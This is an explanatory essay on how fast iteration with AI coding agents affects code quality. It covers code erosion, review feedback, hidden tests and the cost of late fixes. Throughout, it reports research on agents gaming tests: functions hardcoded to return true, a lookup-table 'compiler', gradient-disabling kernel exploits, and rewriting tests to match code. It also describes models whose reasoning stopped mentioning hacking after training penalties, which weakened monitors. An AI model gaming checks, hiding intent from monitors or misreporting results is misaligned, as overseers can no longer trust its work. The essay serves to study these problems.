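Suppose the family-history program has one 100-line function for handling dates, with a complexity of 20, so its weight is 20 × √100 = 200. It also has five 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, so each weighs 4 × √25 = 20. Erosion is 200/300, or 67%. If the agent splits the date function into four pieces with a complexity of 5 each, erosion falls to zero, although the program does the same thing.

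Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The agent kept adding code for each new requirement to that function, which ended up with two nearly identical blocks for each of seven options.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects from GitHub, at up to 30 points in each project's history:

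| | Agents' programs | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Decay is also common in human projects, but less so. The agents' erosion grew about five times as much per step, though that comparison is not very fair, because a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a change to an established project may be only a few lines. The difference in average levels is harder to dismiss, since it was about the same for hobby projects as for major ones.

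Giving three OpenAI models a list of bad habits to avoid cut initial erosion by 34% to 58%. In most cases the code then got worse at about the same rate as without the list, but GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish. With the list, the programs passed all their tests slightly less often on average.

It is less clear how much the decay matters. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next step passed its tests (−0.02) and only a weak one with the next step's cost (0.17). Program size predicted both better. Three to eight steps may be too few for bad structure to take effect, or the agents may cope with tangled code better than people do. The models tested are also several versions old. The benchmark shows that the structure of agents' code usually gets worse with iteration, but not that the worse structure makes later requests fail.

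### What carries over to gamed work

The agents in these experiments had little opportunity to game the tests used to grade them, since they never saw those tests. Cuadron and Gupta also searched 26,355 runs from an earlier version of their experiment for attempts to defeat the grader and confirmed none. The agents' failure rate is therefore almost no evidence of how often agents game a check they can see.

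Defects accumulate the same way whatever their cause. If 2% of accepted increments are gamed and never detected, about a third of 20-increment projects will contain at least one gamed increment (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

Gamed work can also make later work fail, and it may do more damage than an honest mistake, which often leaves most of a function working. The real C compiler that Codex wrote before its lookup table had plenty of bugs, but an agent could have extended it. Because the lookup table contains no compiler, an agent asked to add a new language feature must either start again or add more rows.

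Suppose an agent has bypassed the table library in a demo. If the next increment adds more rows, the reviewer sees another success, and the bypass could go unnoticed through any number of improvements to the demo. Honest mistakes sometimes reveal themselves when the next increment breaks. But when each new check is much like the last, an agent can keep fitting its work to the check, and the reviewer gets no such warning. The defect may then surface all at once when a request goes beyond the usual check.

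Human review would help much more with honest mistakes than with gamed work. In 18% of the FeatureArc stages that failed their new requirements, the hidden tests could not compile, mostly because a function was missing or took the wrong kind of input. Anyone who tried to use that function would have noticed immediately. The failure rates in all three benchmarks are therefore probably higher than they would be on a project with human review.

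The two-state model gives a rough estimate of the difference for the hypothetical reviewer who accepted 20% of honest mistakes and 80% of gamed work. If the agent properly repairs whatever the reviewer rejects, the next stage passes 61% of the time after an honest mistake (0.8 × 70.2% + 0.2 × 22.6%) and 32% of the time after gamed work. This assumes that a gamed stage harms the next one as much as the average failure in FeatureArc did, which nobody has measured.

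Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or honest mistakes. In a project called lkml, two requests had established that a certain function should write a name without a colon after it. While working on a later request for something else, Claude Fable 5 noticed that two of the project's old tests were failing because they still required the colon. It put the colon back and reported "All 87 tests pass", undoing accepted work to satisfy outdated tests. The agent meant well and said what it had done, and the project recovered three requests later. But the cause was much the same as in gaming, because the agent could see the tests but could no longer see what the person had asked for.

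As the code's structure decays, gaming may also become harder to catch. A reviewer faced with a 240-line function may have to fall back on running tests, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did with tangled code. Bypassing a library also adds clutter, because the project then has sorting code in both the library and the demo, and a later agent may fix the wrong version.

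## Whether further rounds remove gaming or refine it

The estimates at the end of the last section assumed that an agent properly repairs whatever the reviewer rejects. Whether it does depends partly on the feedback. Nobody learns anything new about the work when the agent reruns the same tests or the reviewer clicks through the same demo again, but a reviewer who tries something different and reports what went wrong gives the agent new information to work with.

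The leap-year function that recognizes only 2000 and 2024 is wrong for 53 of the 226 years from 1800 to 2025, because it misses every other leap year. Rerunning its three original tests will never reveal these errors. A reviewer who tries one random year per round has a 23% chance of finding an error each time, and will find the first after about four rounds on average. If the agent responds by writing the calendar rule, it fixes all 53 errors at once. If it only adds the reported year to its list, the reviewer will need about 1,000 random checks to find them all.

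### More rounds against the same tests

The SpecBench experiments compared agents' scores on visible and held-out tests. At each search step, the agent revised a version of its program and could run the same visible tests again. If the early versions were merely unfinished, more steps should have closed the gap between the two scores.

Zhao and colleagues found that the typical gap (the average of the middle half of runs) stayed above zero throughout the search for every agent. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, but their gaps clearly increased in later steps. The 90th percentile of the gap stayed high and often grew.

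The team also compared three ways of organizing the search. Linear repeatedly revises a single version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps whichever version has scored best on the visible tests. AIDE branches out from the best version so far and can explore several designs. The typical gap rose late in the search with Linear and AIDE, and was flatter with Autoresearch. But Codex had its largest overall gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE, so no method was reliably safer.

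A program can improve even as the gap between its visible and held-out scores grows. Suppose it goes from passing 50% of the visible tests and 45% of the held-out ones to passing 95% and 65%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 30, but the program is much more useful. In the run that produced the fake compiler, by contrast, the held-out score fell to zero while the visible score nearly doubled. In both cases, the visible score becomes a worse guide to quality.

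An appendix to the SpecBench paper describes an earlier study by the same team that comes closer to showing whether the work itself improved. Three models optimized GPU kernels, small graphics-processor programs that each carry out one operation, such as a step in a neural network. The agent could measure how fast its kernel ran alone. The team then put the kernel into a complete model and measured whether training got faster. A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but training did not speed up, or the full test failed.

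One possible exploit is to disable gradients, the quantities a neural network needs to learn from its errors. This can make the kernel faster in isolation but useless for training.

The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. (The abstract calls these figures hacking rates, but the results section describes them as this difference.) Zhao and colleagues think the early steps captured most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly selected exploits.

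The difference grew by an average of 2.6 points per step over the first 10 steps and about 0.35 points per step over the next 90. Stopping after 10 steps would therefore have avoided more than half of the difference, but a large part had already appeared.

The study's definition of reward hacking is broad enough to include a kernel that is legitimately faster but makes no difference to training because another operation is the bottleneck. The figures therefore mix exploits with legitimate optimizations that didn't help, and the study doesn't report how many of each there were.

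No person was involved in any of these steps, as with the agent's own testing in the loop Ng described. One round by the developer's count may include dozens of rounds against the agent's own checks.

### Asking the agent to criticize itself

The kernel study also tested whether an agent could notice its own gaming. At certain points, the team showed the model its history of code changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark instead of making real improvements. If the model suspected that it was, later prompts included the warning.

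The team tried this on the 43 kernel tasks and on 10 algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing. For the algorithm problems, the agent saw its score on only some of the cases, and the team used all of them to judge whether the program had really improved. The table gives the share of results that counted as reward hacking.

| When the agent reviewed its history | Kernel tasks | Algorithm problems |
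|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score cut reward hacking by 19 points on the kernel tasks, but reward hacking was 21 points higher on the algorithm problems. The reason for reviewing at these moments is that an exploit is most likely to have appeared when the score jumps suddenly. Reviewing after 15% of steps also helped on the kernel tasks, while reviewing after 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for that difference, so the improvement at 15% may be partly luck.

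During self-critique, the agent reviewed the evidence it already had without measuring training speed or running any of the hidden cases, and the search kept rewarding the visible score. The models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, are all about a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognizing their own exploits. But newer models would still have to infer from the code what one run of the full model would have shown directly.

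### An essay that its judge likes better every time

Written feedback can cause the same problem without any tests. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a language model revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, a second copy of the model acted as the judge, scoring each essay against a written rubric and suggesting improvements. The first copy then rewrote the essay.

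The team also hired 23 people with backgrounds in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the people's, and the people's scores fell in the last round. Revision raised the judge's scores without making the essays better for human readers.

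A third copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. The model could therefore score the essays reasonably, and something about following the revisions had distorted its judgment.

Pan and colleagues tested this by varying how many earlier rounds each copy could see. When the writer and the judge saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one, the divergence was no longer statistically significant. The team suspects that seeing the same material leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

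The results also varied by rubric item. For grammar and punctuation, scores from both the judge and the people kept improving. For depth, detail and style, the people's scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few. A writer can add a missing comma when the judge points it out, but advice to show more personality is easier to follow in a way that only the judge appreciates.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Its judge still gave inflated scores, but human readers' scores also rose in the later rounds. Both models are now very old, and an essay can't be tested by running it to see if it crashes, as a program can. Pan and colleagues cite other studies in which repeated self-refinement considerably improved code. The experiment shows that a judge's scores can diverge from human readers' scores within a single conversation, but it doesn't establish how often this happens with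 current agents.

### One message that the work failed

Feedback is more useful when it comes from a check the agent couldn't run. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by rerunning their chains of 20 coding requests with one change. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work before the next request.

The message raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59% on average, so about one in six of the chains that would have ended with a failing test were completed instead. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models, and for three of them it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

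Agents sometimes fix old failures without a message because they come across them while working on the next request. This comparison shows how much the message added for five of the models. Each figure is the share of newly failing tests that passed again at the next request.

| Model | Without a message | After one message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30% | 60% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 16% | 49% |
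| GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 | 12% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 8% | 28% |

Cuadron and Gupta report other repair rates, which are not directly comparable. When the agent worked through the whole chain in one conversation, it repaired a third to a half of its missed requests in one round, and completion rose for every model, by 8 to 16 points. These rates count whole requests, and a single request can have several failing tests. The paper also gives lower rates without specifying the setting. These were a tenth to a third with the bare message and a quarter to a half when the message named the failing test.

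Agents that did repair their work seem to have repaired it properly. Agents failed the next request no more often on repaired code than on code that had passed all along. If the repairs had mostly been narrow patches to satisfy the hidden tests, agents would probably have failed later requests more often.

Restarting the agent on the same code helped only when it was given a message that something was wrong. The agent had usually tested its work already and treated it as finished, so a restart alone gave it no reason to check again.

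### Saying it again or saying what is wrong

A reviewer could also keep rejecting the work until the agent gets it right. Cuadron and Gupta tried this with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the same bare message after each failed repair. The agents fixed about 30% of the missed requests in the first round and had fixed 54% to 59% by the end of the eighth. No round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points.

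If every round had fixed 30% of the remaining misses, eight rounds would have fixed 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). The actual figure is much lower, presumably because agents fix the easy mistakes first. An agent that has misread the request can also keep changing the code without questioning its reading.

One round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds that only rejected the code. In the leap-year example, "This function is wrong" could send the agent to check how the program reads dates, while "it gets 1996 wrong" shows it where to look. So someone who clicks through a new page and describes exactly what happened may get more out of one round than someone who just says "still broken" three times.

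These results concern honest mistakes. Gamed work could be easier to repair, because an agent that stored the expected answers can find the shortcut in its own code. But telling the agent which case failed also gives it one more case to store. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment can't show whether agents would more often remove the shortcut or extend it.

The reviewer also has to notice a flaw before reporting it, and the hidden tests in this experiment detected flaws much better than a person would. The hypothetical reviewer described earlier rejects 80% of honest mistakes and 20% of gamed work. If the agent repairs 40% of the rejected work, one round repairs 32% of the honest mistakes but only 8% of the gamed work. Even if the agent repaired everything rejected, the 80% of gamed work that the reviewer accepted would remain.

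### What extra repairs break

Repair rounds have drawbacks. The single message increased the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent that doesn't know what is wrong may change code that was working, and it can't check the result against the hidden tests. The repairs also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, depending on the model, while the median chain took 182 to 739 calls without them.

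Reviewers can also reject correct work. To measure the harm, Cuadron and Gupta did this at random in 100 chains, using GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. About 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work passing. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points. When half were rejected, most of the benefit of feedback disappeared, but the agents still did no worse than with no feedback.

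This is roughly what we would expect if each false alarm had a 2% chance of causing damage. Two false alarms in a chain of 20 requests would have a 4% chance of causing damage (1 − 0.98²), and ten would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

A reviewer who is usually right can therefore speak up when in doubt without doing much harm. This is less true of strict AI reviewers such as GPT-6 Astra, which rejected correct work at a higher rate than any false-alarm rate tested here.

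Feedback may also help an agent that is trying to get an exploit past the reviewer. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that undetected exploits accumulated over successive review rounds when the experimenters had told the agents to avoid detection.

### When the correction changes the model

All the corrections discussed so far happen while an agent is being used, and they don't change the model. A correction may survive in the code or the conversation, but an agent that starts a new conversation is just as likely to make the same kind of mistake. Developers can change the model through training, which affects everything it does afterward.

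Retraining a reward model on new human judgments can add information about what people want. Developers can also penalize an agent for signs of gaming, but the agent may then learn to hide them.

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help catch gaming, because a model will sometimes write that it intends to get around a test. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI, in which a model was supposed to fix a small code repository. The model wrote that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It then wrote that it could "fudge" the task by making the function always return true.

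Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), an explainer that covers the OpenAI research, describes how researchers penalized a model during training for mentioning gaming in its reasoning. The model then gamed its tasks less often but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the gaming.

Google later did something similar by accident, in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Over the course of training, the language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model's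 reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, there would be 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model discussed would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have seen a 61% improvement.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. The amount of language about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first one. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, because training against checkable rewards often increases gaming anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its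 models write in their reasoning.

A penalty can reduce gaming but increase the amount that goes undetected. Naru News reports that in the OpenAI research, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of exploits in which the agent ended the tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that could also read the agent's reasoning caught 95%. Suppose a penalty cuts this exploit from 20% of attempts to 15% but makes the reasoning useless to the monitor. The share of attempts with an undetected exploit would then rise from 1% to 6%.

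## Whether redoing work stays cheap

Gamed work that passes review may still be discovered later. People who rely on fast iteration can accept this as long as an agent can redo the faulty work in minutes. The reviewer can discard the newest increment and ask for another because nothing depends on it yet and nobody has used it. An accepted increment is harder to undo once later ones use it.

### What a late flaw costs

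The cost of correcting a flaw has four parts:

cost = *d* + *r* + *mw* + *h*

Here *d* is diagnosis (noticing the flaw and tracing its cause), *r* is the repair, *m* is the number of later increments that need rework, *w* is the average effort of reworking and rechecking each one, and *h* is the harm done while people were using the flawed work.

The leap-year function recognizes only 2000 and 2024. If a reviewer tries 1996 before accepting it, the reviewer spends 5 minutes on diagnosis and the agent spends 5 minutes writing the calendar rule.

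Now suppose nobody notices for ten increments. Four of the ten use the function, including a file import that refuses any February 29 in a year the function doesn't recognize. Eventually a user asks why a great-grandmother born on February 29, 1896 is missing. By then the import has refused ten genuine records, and each takes 6 minutes to find and restore. These figures are invented:

| Cost in minutes | Found at review | Found ten increments later |
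|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 5 | 30 |
| Repair | 5 | 5 |
| Rework of dependent increments | 0 | 4 × 15 = 60 |
| Harm while in use | 0 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Total | 10 | 155 |

The late correction takes more than 15 times as much time as the early one, although the repair itself takes 5 minutes in both cases. An agent that could make the repair instantly would halve the total time for the early correction but reduce it by only 3% for the late one.

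Delay alone doesn't cause the increase. If the ten increments had changed only colors and logos, *m* and *h* would be close to zero, and the late correction would take little more work than the early one. Waiting therefore adds little work when the mistake is a misplaced button, but a lot when it is in a function that half the program calls.

Gaming can also make the work harder to repair. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year only needs an added rule about centuries, but correcting the fake compiler means writing a real one. When a gamed increment contains none of the intended work, repairing it takes about as much effort as the original job.

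### The old dispute over late fixes

Software engineers were arguing about this long before coding agents existed. In 1981 Barry Boehm published a curve, drawn from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and other companies, showing that the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. The cost rose less steeply for small projects. In ADTmag (2000), a developer recalled a college professor's steeper version, which ran from $1 for a mistake caught in the requirements to $100,000 for one caught in production. As a student, the developer resolved to make every big decision as early as possible.

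Kent Beck built his method, Extreme Programming (XP), on the opposite assumption. O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes him calling a flattened cost-of-change curve "the technical premise for XP". He accepted that a steep curve would make the method impossible. Agile Modeling's *Examining the Agile Cost of Change Curve* points out that his evidence was anecdotal, drawn from his own experience.

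Beck thought that keeping the cost of change low depends on what people do. According to *Cost Of Change* (2022), he named three things that keep it down: a simple design, automated tests, and plenty of practice in changing the design. Each lowers a different part of the formula. A simple design limits how many increments need rework, tests shorten diagnosis, and practice makes the repair easier. Someone who accepts increment after increment without tests or any attention to the design can't rely on Beck's conclusion, because they haven't met his conditions. And if the agent has gamed the tests, they give people false confidence that they can change the code safely.

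In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind the curve. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or his related works. They then tested for the effect in 171 projects that human teams completed between 2006 and 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a management method in which developers log their time and record when each defect entered the product and when they removed it. A coach checked the logs.

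The table gives the median minutes taken to find a defect, fix it and check the fix, for the earliest and latest checks with enough cases.

| When the defect entered | Earliest check | Latest check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 | 24 |
| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 16 |

Only the threefold rise for planning defects was statistically significant. The calculation divided all the time spent in a check by the number of defects removed there, which tends to exaggerate the time per fix for slow tests that find few defects. If anything, that should have made late fixes look more time-consuming.

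This is good evidence that a steep rise doesn't happen in every project, and it supports Beck more than Boehm. But the median project lasted two months, and the study covered only fixes made before delivery, so *h* was zero or close to it. The teams also reviewed their own work and then inspected each other's, taking much more care than most people take with an agent's output. For fixes after delivery, Menzies and colleagues cite workshop reports from Toshiba and IBM that fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, though nobody published the underlying data.

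### What agents pay to change their own code

AI has revived the argument. Mountain Goat Software, for example, argues on its blog that developers no longer work under the conditions that produced Boehm's curve, because working versions are now cheap to build. Agents do write code cheaply, but the cost of each further change can still rise as a program grows.

In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues found that the mean cost per step grew 2.2-fold from start to end, while the mean size of a change, relative to the program, fell from 97.4% early on to 29.5% late. The cost presumably rose because the agents had more existing code to read and work around.

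This is still cheap in absolute terms. The most expensive model averaged $3.17 per step and most models averaged under $2, far less than the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time. The benchmark measures the cost of adding features, not of repairing flaws in accepted work, but an agent repairing a flaw has to read the same code.

Tidying the code can bring the effort of redoing work back down. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) cites an informal experiment on a 17,000-line file that an agent had written. After a cleanup, an agent needed 83% less input text to make the same change.

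Real projects show the same tension on a larger scale. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study compared their development before and after adoption with that of 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted Cursor.

In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but that gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Much of the added complexity came from having more code. After adjusting for program size, adoption raised complexity by about 9%.

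In a second analysis, the team examined whether complexity slowed projects down later. They report that a doubling of complexity cut the lines added in the following month by 64.5%. But their coefficient (−0.718, with both quantities on logarithmic scales) implies a fall of only 39% (1 − 2^(−0.718)). Adopters saw complexity rise by 42%, for which the same coefficient implies a fall of about 22%.

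That is a real drawback, but too small to cancel a threefold gain. He and his colleagues think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The tools are now old, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a good repair may remove more lines than it adds. The study also didn't count defects or the time spent fixing them.

### How long defects stay

Most of the extra work caused by correcting the leap-year flaw late came from what happened before anyone knew about it, so how long flaws go unnoticed in practice matters more than how fast an agent works.

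*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 212 cases from open-source projects in which one change introduced a defect and a later change fixed it. The changes weren't specifically written by AI. The median time from defect to fix was 88 days, but 125 of the 212 fixes (59%) were rated as less than 15 minutes' work.

One case comes from Pytest, a popular tool for testing Python programs. A contributor changed how it recognizes a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's own copies of other people's code. The change passed tests and review, but environments made with conda, a widely used package manager, lacked the file the new version looked for. As a result, Pytest started collecting tests from installed packages. Users had reported widespread breakage by day 23, and the developers merged a fix on day 25.

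The team also gave the original tasks to agents running 11 different models. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. When the team told them what the defect was, they resolved 91.2% of cases. Agents can usually repair a defect, but someone has to find it first. The benchmark leaves out defects that nobody has found yet, so 88 days is probably too low an estimate for defects in general.

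Even a known flaw can take months to fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find security flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from one reporting program. Among flaws that were fixed, the median time from first report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Faster coding has had no visible effect on that median. But vendors work toward a disclosure deadline, so many may have had a fix ready before they released it.

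*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code written by agents and humans in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines were about as likely as human ones to be changed or deleted, but they underwent corrective changes at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. The extra maintenance was greater in projects that merged more changes without review. This fits the idea that review catches some of these defects early, though such projects may also differ in other ways.

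Two other studies are more favorable to agents. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests and found that agents' code was modified no sooner than human code in the same projects. This is evidence against the fear that agents write throwaway code, but a line can also go unmodified because nobody has noticed that it doesn't work.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) identified the commit (a saved set of changes) that came just before each human bug fix in the same file. These were AI commits only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as AI's share of all commits would predict. This measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed, and Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written. The omission may explain part of the disagreement.

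Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, come closest to measuring how long the flaws themselves last. They ran automatic code checkers before and after 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects, then looked for each new problem in the latest version. Of 464,900 problems they could trace, 22.7% were still there. The share hardly depended on age:

| Time since the commit | Problems still present |
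|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

It looks as though when developers remove these problems, they usually do so within weeks, and the problems that last longer tend to stay. If developers removed them at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones would be left. This is only a rough reading because the groups contain different commits.

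About 89% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Some of the others were bugs. In a project called Firecrawl, an agent passed along an undefined variable, which crashed the program whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. A code checker can spot an undefined variable, but it would not flag the two-year list in the leap-year function, so these figures don't measure how much gamed work survives. There was also no human comparison.

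### Having an agent rebuild everything

A person could avoid much of this by having an agent write the whole product again instead of repairing old code and everything built on it. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) takes a strong form of this view, treating the specification as the real program and the code as "disposable and regenerable at any time". A rebuild would also remove the tangled structure that builds up over many increments.

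In the family-history example, suppose the agent can rebuild all eleven increments in 10 minutes. The owner skips the 30 minutes of diagnosis as well as the repair and rework, but still has to spend 5 minutes checking each new increment and 60 minutes restoring records. The total is 10 + 55 + 60, or 125 minutes instead of 155, a saving of only 30 minutes. Treude argues more generally that agents reduce the effort of writing a replacement, but not necessarily the effort of verifying it, connecting it to other systems or moving the existing data across.

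The owner also had no reason to rebuild until a user complained. Because the owner skipped the diagnosis, they haven't learned what to change in the request. The agent gets the same sentence and the same three tests, so it may well produce the same list of two years. Even if it doesn't, it may introduce a new error in any of the other ten increments. A rebuild helps reliably only when the person first changes the request or the check, which requires knowing what was wrong.

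A loose specification also makes rebuilding riskier because, after many rounds of correction, much of what the person wanted exists only in the code. Treude imagines a payment service whose old code contains a safeguard that someone added after a failure but never documented or tested. Agents rebuild the service without the safeguard, the replacement passes every test, and the old failure can happen again.

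The published examples suggest that rebuilding works when people have written a lot down. In one example, described by Treude, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times, and all three versions passed the 37 evaluations. The records it worked from, including the evaluations, came to 805 lines, 3.4 times the length of the module. In the other, agents replaced about half a million lines of code with a new system, using the old code, including its bugs, as the specification. The team had to throw away the first set of tests an agent wrote for the job because they checked nothing.

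New code also can't undo what the old code did. The import rejected a record of a birth on February 29, 1896, and if the user has since deleted the original file, the corrected program has nothing to import. The user may have decided the date was a mistake and entered March 1 instead, and a cousin may have copied that into another family tree. The rebuilt program won't flag March 1, 1896, because it is a valid date.

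## Which checks let fast iteration correct itself

The cousin's family tree would show the right birthday if someone had imported one record from 1896 before accepting the leap-year function. The reviewer had time to do that but no reason to think of it. An extra check is useful when it covers something the visible check leaves out.

### Tests the agent never sees

Testing the leap-year function on three held-out years, such as 1896, 1900 and 1996, would expose both the two-item list and the honest "divisible by four" mistake. Someone has to choose the cases and work out the right answers, which takes a minute for leap years and much longer for a database.

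These cases are informative only while the agent can't fit its work to them. Once the reviewer reports that 1896 failed, that year becomes part of the visible check, and a later pass on it is weak evidence that the work is correct. The reviewer can move it into the project's ordinary tests to catch regressions and add a new year to the hidden list. A message saying only that the work failed, like the ones in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, reveals much less than naming the year.

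Hidden tests also lose value when a team uses them to choose between versions, even if the agent never learns the results. Suppose an agent writes ten versions of a program, each with a 70% chance of passing any given test, and the team keeps whichever scores best on 100 hidden tests. The winner will score about 77% on average, although it is no better than the others. With only ten hidden tests, it will score about 90%. The team would need a second set of hidden tests to estimate the winner's true pass rate.

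Even a fresh set of tests can miss errors. Zhao and colleagues warn that their held-out tests are finite, so a small gap between visible and held-out scores doesn't prove that a program is correct. A program that fails one case in ten will still pass 30 random cases about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to other systems, has built its way of developing software on hidden tests. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, describes a "software factory" in which people neither write nor review code. Early on, the agents took shortcuts such as making a function always return "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test stored with the code to match whatever the code did.

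The team switched to scenarios, which are descriptions of how a user would carry out a whole task, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of the services its product connects to, including Okta, Slack and Google Docs, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

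Some outside evidence suggests that this produces working software. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, recalls seeing demos of the agent system, the imitation services and a swarm of simulated testers on a visit in October 2025, three months after the team formed. The team has since released about 32,000 lines of code for a tool that stores conversation histories. It released the agent system itself only as a detailed specification, which users can give to their own coding agents.

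The software's reliability is unverified. McCarthy writes that long coding runs began to "compound correctness rather than error" with a model from October 2024, but he gives no defect rates and no comparison with code that people reviewed. He also doesn't say what information the agents get when a scenario fails. His description of scenarios "driving" the agents until they converge suggests that they receive some of the results. If so, the team would need to hold back other scenarios to measure quality.

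Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the concern that AI models writing and judging the same software may share blind spots. It also notes that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. A weak judge would make such a score hard to interpret. Suppose the judge accepts 92% of good runs and 77% of bad ones, the rates at which Claude Opus 5.5 accepted correct and wrong code in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment. The score would be 89% if the software satisfied users in 80% of runs, and 86% if it satisfied them in only 60%. StrongDM's judges could be much more accurate than this, because judging what a program does may be easier than judging its code. A team can only find out by comparing some of the judges' verdicts with people's.

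The factory is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer each day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. But a small team doesn't have to pay for the whole factory to keep a dozen scenarios in a folder the agent can't open.

### Showing the agent more tests

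Instead of hiding tests, a team could show the agent better ones. Zhao and colleagues tried this at three levels and always used the same held-out tests to measure the gap:

- Single-feature tests check one feature at a time.
- The second level adds tests that combine several features.
- The third level adds combinations about as hard as those in the held-out tests.

With the combined tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks.

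Zhao and colleagues think richer tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no reason to. In the database task, the agent could have made joining and grouping work together earlier, but no test required it until the richer tests were added. The compiler's parts depend heavily on each other, and the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests that required conflicting changes to the code.

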